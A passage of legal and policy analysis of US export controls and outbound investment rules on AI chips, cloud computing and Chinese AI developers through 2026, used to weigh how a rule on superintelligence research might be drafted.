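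Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, around the new limits. It scores 2,368, with a density of about 2.9, which puts it just outside both branches of the lower tier. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, this time without first rewriting the threshold. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, a criterion that comes from the end-use rule in section 744.23.

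### Supercomputers and chip factories

Like a traditional catch-all, section 744.23 requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a covered item will go into a specified end use in China. But it defines those end uses by technical capability, and the requirement applies even if the exporter does not know whether they serve the military.

The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 20 metres square and three metres high. A few thousand modern AI chips can reach this level. A supplier that knows its parts are for such a machine needs a licence whether the owner plans to forecast the weather or model a nuclear explosion.

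The 2022 rule for chip factories was similar. It covered plants making any of these chips: processors with three-dimensional transistors or features of 16 nanometres or smaller, storage chips with at least 128 layers, and working memory at 18 nanometres or below. Exporters needed a licence for any item subject to the EAR if they knew it was for developing or producing chips at one of these plants. For some chip-making items, they also needed a licence if they knew the item was for a chip factory but could not find out how advanced the factory was.

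One company called this an unprecedented shift in the burden of finding out the facts. BIS replied that it had done the same in the missile rule, where an unknown range counts against the exporter, and in a 2014 rule on equipment for Russian oil projects. Those precedents are fair because an exporter can recognise a rocket, an oil project or a chip factory without knowing its technical details.

Even with these definitions, companies asked whether the end use included things like the office network of a supercomputer manufacturer or the air conditioning in a chip plant. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that the rule didn't cover items not used in the listed activities, but said it took an "expansive view" of what counts as used in development or production. It left exporters to work out whether an item was connected to those activities. A superintelligence rule would raise the same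 question about cloud storage, office software and salaries.

Another commenter pointed out that a Chinese customer could buy a computer below the limit and later upgrade it with parts from someone else. The upgrade would make the customer's end-use statement useless to the exporter, even if it was true when signed. The commenter asked for a published list of known supercomputer sites, and BIS said it would keep adding them to the Entity List. An AI model can also change after a supplier has checked its intended use, because a developer can train it further or give it new tools.

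The rule applied to a plant that "fabricates" advanced chips, and a company asked BIS whether this included a plant that only hoped to do so. BIS added guidance saying that such aspirations were a red flag requiring further checks. This is a sensible compromise for factories, where an exporter can look at the equipment orders and construction schedule. Several AI companies openly aspire to superintelligence, and if that were a red flag, every one of their suppliers would have to investigate, but it is less clear what those suppliers could look at.

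### "Support" and the "could involve" power

The end-use rules above cover items subject to US jurisdiction, but an American engineer can also help a Chinese factory by repairing a foreign-made machine that US export law does not cover. Section 744.6 addresses that kind of help by forbidding "US persons" to "support" certain weapons and military-intelligence activities without a licence, wherever they are and whatever equipment they use. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone physically in the United States.

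The rules define "support" broadly to cover shipping or transferring an item, making such a shipment easier, and performing a contract or service that may assist the prohibited activity. Normally the restriction applies only if the American knows about the weapons connection. But BIS can also require a licence for an activity that "could involve" prohibited support, by notifying particular people in writing or by publishing a regulation.

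In October 2022 BIS used the second method to notify every US person at once. It named three classes of work in China:

- shipping or servicing any item, or facilitating this, when it would help to develop or produce chips at a covered advanced plant;
- doing the same with certain chip-making items when the American could not tell how advanced the plant's chips were;
- doing the same with particular advanced chip-making equipment, regardless of the end use or end user.

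The legal basis for the third class is still support for weapons of mass destruction, but an American needs a licence because of the machine involved, whatever the customer's purpose. Weinstein and Wolf observed in a CSET article that this put helping an advanced Chinese chip plant on the same legal footing as helping to build a nuclear weapon, and they left open whether it should.

A commenter asked why Americans who knew of no weapons use should need a licence because the government theorised that there might be one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that China's use of chips in weapons work justified a higher duty to know. It accepted that some of the listed activities might have nothing to do with weapons, but thought there was a "significant possibility" that they did. Americans who disagreed could make their case in a licence application, though BIS would presume refusal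 for most Chinese-owned plants.

It was also unclear how much Americans had to know about the plant itself for the US-person control to apply to them. HSF Kramer's *BIS Releases FAQs on the Interim Advanced Computing Rule* (2022) reported BIS as saying that the control applied even to someone who did not know the work was for a covered facility. In 2023 BIS emphasised that the control contained knowledge provisions, and that it expected people to evaluate information they received in the normal course of business. These statements are hard to reconcile fully. An engineer would be safer relying on the later statement, but BIS had not yet made it in October 2022.

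### American engineers at Chinese chip plants

The US-person control took effect on 12 October 2022, five days after BIS announced it. That week, according to Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*, the American equipment makers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research were withdrawing or preparing to withdraw staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's leading memory chip maker. SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that dozens of technical support staff were leaving and that KLA and Lam had paused upgrades to chip-making tools.

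Naura, a Beijing equipment maker, told its American engineers to stop research and development work immediately, a source told the South China Morning Post (*Tech war*). The Chinese company YMTC asked employees who were US citizens or green-card holders to leave. The Dutch company ASML was still working out which factories the rule covered, according to an internal memo seen by the newspaper.

On 28 October BIS published answers to common questions about the rule. According to TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working*, Americans needed licences to authorise or carry out shipments of covered equipment, or to service it, but could continue clerical and administrative work. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Publishes FAQs for Export Controls* (2022) explained that they could also carry out some decisions made by non-Americans, provided those decisions did not relate directly to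 supplying or servicing items for covered plants. Almost any direct help with servicing remained off limits.

Some of the people who stopped work in mid-October may not have needed to. The companies had five days to interpret a complicated regulation with criminal penalties, and sending everyone home was safer. BIS defended the short notice by saying that a delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. That argument makes sense for the equipment controls, but it is weaker as a reason for leaving engineers unsure whether they could do paperwork.

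After the clarification, two executives of AMEC, another Chinese equipment maker, resigned to comply with the US requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements*. Their departure reduced its core technical team from nine to seven. Its founder and chief executive, Gerald Yin, stayed despite his reported US citizenship. AMEC said the departures would not harm its ability to innovate, though a company in that position would probably say so even if they did.

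These reports show that a US-person control can interrupt technical work within days, even when nothing is shipped. They do not show how much the withdrawals slowed Chinese chip-making, because BIS restricted equipment and parts at the same time. Commenters warned that companies could replace Americans with engineers of other nationalities, and that some Americans might give up their citizenship to keep working in China, which BIS strongly discouraged but could not prevent.

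Universities worried that teaching Chinese students or collaborating with Chinese colleagues might count as support. In 2023 BIS clarified that the chip-related US-person control does not cover published information or information that arises from fundamental research (broadly, research meant for open publication). Weinstein and Wolf had described US-person controls as applying even when the underlying technology came from fundamental research, so the chip control is narrower than the controls they described. A similar exclusion in a superintelligence rule would protect academic work, but it would also exempt any important method that its inventors planned to publish.

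### Did the end-use approach fail?

In 2020, officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said exporters could no longer reliably identify civilian customers, and in 2022 they said this had weakened controls that depended on what exporters knew. They then set a chip threshold that applies to hospitals and missile designers alike. If a government with intelligence agencies and decades of experience could not separate civilian from military uses of a chip, it seems unlikely to be able to separate commercial AI research from superintelligence research.

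However, the government kept adding end-use rules while it built the thresholds. The 2023 revision added two more end-use rules to prevent evasion. Section 744.23 covers common parts and unlisted tools that no chip threshold would cover, and the government cited the risk of supercomputer use to stop sales of the H20, which the threshold had missed. Thresholds also worked poorly on their own. Nvidia designed around the first within weeks and around the second soon after the government announced it. Cremean (2025) goes further in *AI Export Controls*, arguing that controls on AI hardware bring only limited benefits even when officials implement them efficiently.

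The 2022 rules suggest that exporters could no longer distinguish military from civilian purposes, but could still apply end uses defined by something observable, such as a factory's process or a computer's size. This is a problem for a superintelligence rule meant to avoid technical limits, because the end-use rules that survived in China all depend on them. A drafter could still get some of the benefit of an end-use rule by defining the prohibited project technically and then covering every chip, service or method that someone knowingly supplies to it.

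### The rules in late 2026

The combination of thresholds, end-use rules and US-person controls was still in place in late 2026, although the government had become more willing to license some sales. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips sold to China, up to a total processing performance of 21,000 and subject to a limit on memory bandwidth. This covers Nvidia's H200, which is several times as powerful as the A100 that set the original limit. Officials relaxed the threshold but attached conditions, including a ban on military use by the buyers, so they were again relying partly on what customers would do with the chips.

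Controls on remote access, by contrast, became stricter. In 2023 a commenter warned that Chinese companies could avoid the supercomputer rule by renting computing power in other countries. BIS said it shared the concern but was still considering a response. In a May 2025 statement, it tried applying its older weapons catch-alls to the training of AI models. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres addresses the problem the commenter raised.

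## The 2025 US statement on training AI models

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on when its existing catch-all controls on weapons might apply to training an AI model. Chinese companies could not freely buy the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries. The Trump administration had just announced plans to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and it had no replacement ready.

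The two-page policy statement that BIS (2025) issued on 13 May is probably the closest the US government had come by then to a knowledge-based end-use control on AI development. It also raises a difficulty that the weapons rules mostly avoid. A long-range drone already has a settled purpose when an oven cures its parts, but people will mostly decide the uses of a general-purpose model after chips have trained it.

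### Three activities

BIS determined that access to advanced chips for AI training "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence in Macau and in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It then listed three activities that "may trigger" a licence requirement.

The first is supplying advanced chips, or servers containing them, to anyone who will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in one of those places. Suppose a distributor in California sold servers to a data centre in Malaysia. At the time, BIS did not require a licence merely because of the destination, but the distributor might still have needed one if it knew that the data centre would use the servers to train a model for a company in Hangzhou.

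The second activity is a change of end use or end user for chips that a data centre already has. If the Malaysian firm bought its servers to serve local banks and later turned them over to the Hangzhou company, it might need a licence even though the chips never left the building. An exporter who learns of a prohibited use only after delivery has broken no rule, so the duty falls on whoever holds the chips when their use changes. A superintelligence rule would need a similar provision, because a laboratory can switch a cluster of chips from one project to another in an afternoon.

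The third is support by a US person, including any contract, service or employment that "may assist" such training. This could cover an American engineer who keeps the Malaysian servers running. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that the chips need not be under US jurisdiction.

BIS defined training as feeding a model large quantities of data while using optimisation algorithms to improve its performance. The definition sets no minimum size and does not cover running a finished model.

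### One condition or two?

According to the sentence that introduces them, the three activities may need a licence if the company or person involved knows that the model "will be used" for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Each activity also has its own knowledge condition, but these conditions mention only training for parties headquartered in the listed countries.

On a narrow reading, the exporter must know both that someone will train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve weapons or military intelligence. On a broad reading, the exporter need only know about the training and where the company is headquartered, because BIS has already determined that such training can serve those purposes.

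Law firms disagreed about this within days. A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded* and Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025) apply the weapons condition to all three activities. Arnold & Porter also take this narrow view, but describe the required knowledge as knowing that a model "may serve" those purposes, which is easier to prove than knowing that it will.

Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) reads the statement broadly, arguing that the potential BIS identified would trigger the catch-all controls because knowledge is defined to include awareness of a high probability. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden era AI diffusion rule* likewise describes a "prohibitive policy" that extends to Americans who support the training and to outside cloud providers.

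Some firms described the weapons condition less consistently. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) includes it for chip exports but omits it when describing support by Americans and in its conclusion. Steptoe describes the guidance as covering models used for weapons or military intelligence, then gives the example of an exporter who knows only that a data centre will train a model for a company headquartered in China.

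Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* offers a way to reconcile the two conditions. An exporter first checks whether the training is for a company from one of the listed countries. If it is, that is a red flag, and the exporter must then work out whether it has knowledge of a weapons or intelligence use. Ignoring the red flag could be enough for BIS to bring a case.

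The narrow reading is legally stronger. The weapons condition comes before the list and grammatically applies to everything in it. The regulations behind the statement also require knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and BIS presented the statement as policy, not as an amendment to those regulations. BIS's wording also supports the narrow reading. In separate guidance that day, it wrote that there was "a high probability" that companies had needed a licence to design and produce certain Chinese chips. For AI training it wrote only of "potential", and a possibility does not amount to knowledge under the EAR.

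But a company deciding whether to accept a contract has to predict what BIS will do, and BIS has given it reasons to worry about a broad reading. The old rules already required a licence when an exporter had specific knowledge of a weapons use, so it is hard to see why BIS would make a new determination about AI training that covered only those cases. An ambiguous statement can therefore deter nearly as much business as a broad one.

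### A cloud provider with a Chinese customer

Suppose the Hangzhou company, which runs shopping sites and sells office software, asks to rent 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips from the Malaysian data centre for three months. DeepSeek used about the same number of similar chips to train V3. The company plans to train a general-purpose language model that can translate, write code and analyse images. It has no known military customers.

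On the narrow reading, the provider can take the job without a licence. It knows where the customer is based and what the chips will be used for, but it has no particular reason to think the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence.

Under Morrison Foerster's approach, the provider has to ask more questions first. It might request a list of the model's intended customers and a written promise not to supply intelligence agencies. If the answers are convincing, it can go ahead. Even if the answers are honest, the provider may learn little about how the model will be used in the future, since the Hangzhou company could win a military contract a year later without retraining it.

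On the broad reading, the provider needs a licence as soon as it knows where the customer is headquartered and what kind of job it is, regardless of what the customer plans to do with the model.

| What the provider knows | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company will train a general-purpose model | No licence | Licence |
| The same company refuses to say who will use the model | Red flag to resolve before proceeding | Licence |
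| A Chinese military-intelligence agency will use the model | Licence | Licence |
| A Japanese company will train the same model for its own products | No licence | No licence |
| A Chinese company will only run a model that it has already trained for its shops | No licence | No licence |

Even the narrow reading could become very broad for a general-purpose model. Arnold & Porter note that the military-intelligence rule applies when an item is intended "entirely or in part" for such a use. If the Hangzhou company plans to publish its model for anyone to download, the provider may well realise that some Chinese intelligence unit will probably try it. An aggressive official could argue that this is awareness of a high probability of military-intelligence use. The provider could reply that the chips were intended to build an office assistant, and that a stranger's later download is too remote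 to count. The provider's argument seems better, but it depends on how remote a use the rule covers, which BIS did not address.

It was also unclear whether renting out chips counted as a transfer at all. In advisory opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, BIS had said that a company providing computing capacity online was generally not exporting anything. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that these opinions were specific to their facts and were never a complete set of rules for cloud computing. BIS called the 2025 statement an "update" to its advisory opinions but did not say which ones it had changed. The provider could therefore argue that it was still the end user of its own chips and was only selling a service. The American engineer could not rely on this argument, because the control on support applies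 even when no one transfers a chip.

### Red flags and the 10-megawatt marker

A companion document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), gave chip sellers 11 new red flags and seven checks to make on their customers. Several of the red flags are about smuggling, such as a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run the chips, or a customer who orders a large number of chips to a home address.

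Two of the red flags together apply to nearly every customer, so they do not help a seller decide whom to question. The first is that the customer received no advanced chips before October 2022, when the chip controls began. This is true of every AI company founded after that date. The second is that the customer did receive advanced chips before then but has bought significantly more since, which will be true of most older customers during an AI boom.

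A cloud provider also raises a red flag if it cannot confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. BIS suggested that sellers obtain a written assurance that the provider is not giving such companies access to advanced chips for AI training. The assurance does not mention weapons or military intelligence, which is the best evidence that BIS wanted companies to behave as if the broad reading were correct. Elsewhere the guidance refers to training that "may support" weapons or intelligence uses, although the policy statement requires knowledge that the model "will" be used for them. Using "may" instead of "will" in a superintelligence rule would enormously widen its scope, because a great many research projects may lead to superintelligence but few will.

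BIS also told sellers to look more closely at data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips, because these could supply enough computing power to train models for companies in countries of concern. The guidance does not require a licence at that level. An H100 needs very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 10 megawatts would power about 7,000 of them. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about three megawatts, so a data centre well below 10 megawatts could have trained V3. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the computing power available below 10 megawatts grows every year.

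BIS was trying to prevent a particular use of AI models, but it mainly told companies to check addresses, ownership and electrical capacity. A chip seller could find these out, though they are little help in judging whether a model is dangerous. None of the red flags concerns the model itself, so a seller does not have to ask about its size, training data or possible capabilities.

Skipping the checks is not itself a violation, but A&O Shearman warn that BIS could treat it as wilful avoidance of the facts, and so as evidence of knowledge.

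### Punishment without a violation

In the policy statement, BIS also warns foreign companies that it may add them to the Entity List, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs", if they train models on behalf of Chinese companies and those models "could support" weapons or military-intelligence uses.

Even if the Malaysian provider is confident that the narrow reading is correct and that it knows of no military use, BIS could still list it, and its American suppliers would then need licences to sell it more chips. Arnold & Porter observe that the warning extends to parties that lack the necessary knowledge or whose work has no other connection to US export law. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares it to a "secondary sanction", a penalty that a government imposes on foreigners for dealings its own laws do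 not forbid them.

The warning removes most of the protection that a knowledge requirement is supposed to give. A company that honestly does not know about a prohibited use has a defence against a fine, but not against being listed. A superintelligence rule with a similar power would let officials cut off a foreign laboratory's chip supply without proving what its researchers knew, so researchers doing ordinary work could no longer rely on the rule to protect them.

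### Enforcement and bills in Congress

No public enforcement case up to December 2026 appears to be based on the policy statement. According to WilmerHale, a senior BIS official said around the time of the statement's release that the bureau planned larger penalties for companies that had ignored red flags or failed to make adequate checks. The statement may have led cloud providers to turn customers away, but such refusals leave no court record.

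Congress assumed that renting chips was still largely unregulated. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would let BIS require licences when foreigners use controlled items over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Senator McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips they access remotely (Senator McCormick's office, 2025). His comment suggests that the broad reading of the 2025 statement is not settled law, though sponsors have a reason to make the gap they are closing sound large.

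Specialists outside Congress were more cautious but broadly agreed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says existing controls do not "clearly reach" rented computing. It supports the bill but argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. At the end of July 2026, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* reported that US controls did not generally stop data centres from selling remote access to Chinese customers, although Americans who supported certain activities might still need a licence. The Senate had not yet voted on the bill at that point.

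According to Latham & Watkins, the Senate version specifically mentions access for training models that can help someone design, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction. It also mentions models capable of offensive cyber operations, or of surveillance that would undermine human rights. This approach depends on what a model will be able to do, so it could cover a developer with purely commercial plans. It suits general-purpose models better than the 2025 statement does, and would probably suit superintelligence better too. But someone would have to predict a model's abilities before it is trained, and developers are often surprised by what their models can do.

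In June 2026, lawmakers also proposed a lighter measure, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*). American providers could then report a suspicion without having to decide whether it amounted to knowledge.

BIS itself moved further towards a test based on headquarters. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) says an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese firms buy chips without licences, and that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had been a gap. Lawyers quoted in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech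 firms?* (2026) saw the announcement as more a clarification than a new restriction. The announcement concerned buying chips, so it did not settle the question of renting them.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, largely turns the broad reading into law, but with a threshold. The requirement still depends on what the exporter knows. It now applies when the exporter knows that a data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or the other listed places, even if the exporter knows of no weapons or military intelligence use. Those uses remain only as the government's reason for the rule.

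Morrison Foerster give the threshold as a combined total processing performance of 12 million. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly a tenth of what a 10-megawatt data centre could hold. The Malaysian provider's 2,000 chips total almost 32 million, so it would now need a licence for the Hangzhou job. Splitting the work between buildings would not avoid this requirement if they were networked to operate as a unified whole, because the rule would count their chips together. The control also applies when a data centre changes the use of chips it already has, as the second activity in the 2025 statement did. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

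The new rule is also broader than the statement in that it covers computing for running models as well as training them. But if the Hangzhou company wanted the chips only to suggest products to its shoppers, the exemption for recommender systems would apply.

Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says the rule narrows BIS's older opinions on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn them. The licence requirement applies to supplying the chips or changing their use, so BIS could restrict the cloud rental business without treating each customer's login as an export.

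Data centres already supplying this much computing to such companies have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster call the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "contestable". The government is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster encourage companies to comment on the threshold and how the rule adds up linked data centres.

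The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in a footnote that an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, had replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An "advanced SI model" is therefore an advanced AI model, and the rule would treat a coding assistant and an attempt to build superintelligence the same way if they used the same chips for the same customer.

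Below the threshold, the older weapons catch-alls still apply. If the Hangzhou company asked for 500 H100s instead of 2,000, the Malaysian provider would have to work out what it knew about the model's eventual uses and whether BIS would consider that enough to trigger the controls.

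## The US rule on investment in Chinese AI: intended use or computing power

Export controls mostly restrict the supply of goods, technology and services. American investors can also help a Chinese AI company with money, management advice, contacts and hiring. In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury Department to restrict such investments. The department's regulations, usually called part 850 after their place in the federal code, took effect on 2 January 2025.

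Part 850 covers an AI system based on either its intended use or the computing power used to train it. Drafters of a superintelligence rule might combine the two tests in the same way if they worried that officials could rarely prove what a laboratory intended. In October 2026, however, Treasury proposed dropping both tests and banning investment in all Chinese AI developers.

### Prohibited and notifiable investments

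The rule applies to US persons who invest in companies that do certain work on AI, chips or quantum technology and are from, or closely tied to, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. It covers buying a stake in a private company, forming a joint venture and making some loans that can be converted into shares. It generally excludes publicly traded shares and some passive stakes in funds, which are less likely to bring a company anything besides money.

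The U.S. Treasury's 2024 final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, divides the remaining deals into two tiers. An investor may not make a prohibited investment unless Treasury grants an exemption in the national interest. A notifiable investment can go ahead, but the investor has until 30 days after completing it to report it, so officials may first learn of the deal after it is complete.

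| Tier | Covered by use | Covered by training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | AI designed exclusively for, or intended by its developer for, military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | More than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences |
| Notifiable | Other AI designed for one of those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | More than 10^23 operations |

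A system needs to meet only one of these tests. Suppose a Chinese start-up makes image-recognition software for drones. The rule bars Americans from investing if the software can only pick out military targets, or if the start-up sells mainly to farmers but also intends the software for the army. The notifiable military category therefore seems to cover few cases, since a company that designs software partly for soldiers will normally intend soldiers to use it.

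The lower limit for biological data covers models trained mainly on sequences such as DNA and proteins. These models tend to be much smaller than language models, so a single limit set for chatbots would miss most of them, even though some might help a user design a pathogen or toxin. The limit has no exception for medicine. American investors could not invest in a Chinese company that used 2 × 10^24 operations to train a protein model for drug discovery, but would only have to report an investment in one that used the same amount to train a chatbot.

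### What an investor has to find out

Treasury's definition of knowledge resembles the one in the EAR. However, an exporter who sees no red flag can generally rely on what a customer says, while an investor must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" before the deal. If the investor does not, Treasury may conclude that it had reason to know whatever the inquiry would have revealed.

Under the rule, Treasury will consider factors including the questions the investor asked, the public and non-public information it checked, and the written assurances it obtained or tried to obtain. Treasury will also consider whether the investor ignored evasive answers or deliberately avoided learning something.

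Investors objected that such inquiries would be hard to make in China. The company seeking money holds much of the information and may treat it as a trade secret, and an outsider often cannot verify its answers. Several commenters asked for a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee against punishment for anyone who took specified steps, such as asking a standard set of questions. Treasury refused and said it would judge each inquiry on all the circumstances. But it accepted that some facts would be hard to establish, and suggested that an investor who saw no warning signs might ask the company for written assurances.

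The duty is fairly reasonable for a venture capital fund, which may negotiate for weeks and can decline to invest if the company will not share its records. It would be harder on a cloud provider with thousands of customers, and harder still on a scientist who shares a result with a colleague at another laboratory.

The use test also requires the investor to know what someone else intends. An oven maker selling to a drone factory needs to know what the factory makes, but an investor in a general-purpose AI company may need to know what its managers plan to do with a model that could serve almost any purpose. Under the compute test, the investor needs to know only the amount of computing power, though the company may be the only one that has that figure.

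If an investor gains actual knowledge after the deal that the rule would have covered it, the investor has 30 days to notify Treasury. The Ohio oven company had no comparable duty when it learned about long-range drones after delivery. Such a duty could be useful for research, where people often understand what a result is good for only after they finish the work.

### A general-purpose assistant near the threshold

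Suppose an American venture fund wants to buy a stake in the Hangzhou company that planned to rent 2,000 H100 chips. The company is training a general-purpose assistant. It has no military customers, wants none, and does not intend the assistant for cybersecurity or robots. The fund therefore has to work out how many computing operations the company used.

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If the company achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a reasonable figure for a large training run, the 2,000 chips perform about 8 × 10^17 operations a second. They pass the notification threshold of 10^23 operations after about 35 hours. By the end of the planned three-month rental, they have performed about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the fund can invest but must tell Treasury.

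A 140-day run would use about 9.6 × 10^24 operations, so the investment would still be notifiable, but a 150-day run would use just over 10^25, and the fund could not invest. The company would have the same plans for both assistants, and users might not notice any difference between them.

The rental contract alone would not show whether the training run exceeded the limit, because the total computation also depends on how efficiently the company used the chips. If they ran at 38 per cent of maximum speed instead of 40, the 150-day run would fall below the limit. A careful fund would ask for the training logs, or at least for a written statement of the total.

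### What each test catches and misses

The use test covers small military systems that a compute threshold would miss. A program that identifies tanks in aerial photographs might need less than a millionth of 10^25 operations, but investors could not fund its developer because of what the program is for.

The compute test covers the 150-day assistant even though its developer has no prohibited purpose. This is the test's main advantage for general-purpose AI, because neither the fund nor Treasury has to guess who will use the model in two years.

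Neither test would have prohibited investment in the 140-day assistant, even if the Chinese army later downloaded it and found it useful. DeepSeek's V3 would also have fallen below the compute threshold for the ban. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters used for each token, or fragment of text, times the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion such parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the limit.

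The threshold also counts only the computing power used in training. A company can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, or by building software around a model that someone else trained. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, built an AI agent largely on other companies' models. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says Treasury struggled to justify reviewing the American firm Benchmark's investment in Manus. Rhodium attributes the difficulty to Manus's move to Singapore, but the threshold would not have helped much either, because Manus had done little training of its own.

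An intention test would cover a small team that openly said it was trying to build superintelligence with a new method that needed little computing power. A large laboratory that avoided the word "superintelligence" would still fall under a compute test. A small laboratory could escape both tests if it kept quiet about its aims or aimed only to improve its product.

### Treasury's reasons and the objections to them

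Treasury wanted to stop American investors from speeding up Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance and cyber capabilities without cutting off ordinary investment. In explaining the rule, Treasury pointed to governments that direct companies to acquire technology for national security and compel them to hand it over. If a government can do that, a developer's commercial plans for a powerful model offer little reassurance about how it will be used. This is probably the best argument for adding a compute test to a use test, and BIS had used similar reasoning about military-civil fusion.

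The argument applies less well to superintelligence. Part of the concern is that the system itself could be dangerous, whoever owns it and whatever they want it for. The developer's commercial plans are therefore even less reassuring, but a list of bad uses is also a less helpful starting point.

The two tiers were a compromise. Treasury reserved the ban for technology that poses a "particularly acute" threat and used notifications to learn how much Americans were investing in the rest. Some commenters asked Treasury to drop the notifications, and one argued that they would do nothing about the threat. Others called the whole rule too broad, or said it rested on misconceptions about Chinese businesses. Treasury answered that the two tiers limited the burden on investors while giving officials information for future policy.

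The exact limits were also a matter of judgement. In July 2024, Treasury proposed 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 operations for the general ban, a hundredfold range, and it later chose 10^25.

A commenter also challenged the rule's legal basis. Treasury relied on a law that lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a national emergency but exempts the export of information. The commenter argued that the rule was really an attempt to control access to expertise and professional networks, which the exemption would protect. Treasury replied that the rule covered only investments, not giving a Chinese company access to expertise or contacts. A superintelligence rule that restricted research findings could not avoid the exemption so easily. The emergency law also requires a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so it would be a poor basis for restricting American laboratories.

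### Notifications and the first penalty

Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in AI and chips in the programme's first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Some investors therefore complied, but the total combines AI and chip investments and does not measure how many funds dropped a deal because of the ban.

In October 2026, Treasury announced its first penalty under the Outbound Investment Security Program, a $200,000 fine against a company called Amidi. A Chinese fund that Amidi controlled had invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, and Amidi had not reported the investment. The fine was more than twice the amount invested (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026).

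The company's business suggests that the deal was notifiable because the company's AI was intended to control robots, not because of the computing power used to train it. If so, the use test produced the first penalty, but no one would have had to prove a hidden military purpose, because the test depended on the company's industry, which an investor could identify from its marketing material.

### The 2025 law and the 2026 proposal

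Part 850 was originally based on Biden's order, which a later president could have withdrawn. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), as part of the annual defence law for fiscal year 2026. The act requires Treasury to write new rules. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) notes that the act did not immediately change the existing ones.

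Congress kept the knowledge condition, and the act applies to "knowingly" engaging in covered transactions, according to Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025). The act also requires Treasury to set up a way for investors to get confidential feedback on a planned deal, according to Latham & Watkins' *Congress Enacts Changes to Outbound Investment Security Program* (2025). A similar service would help a laboratory unsure whether a superintelligence rule covered its project, if the officials answering had the technical knowledge to judge it.

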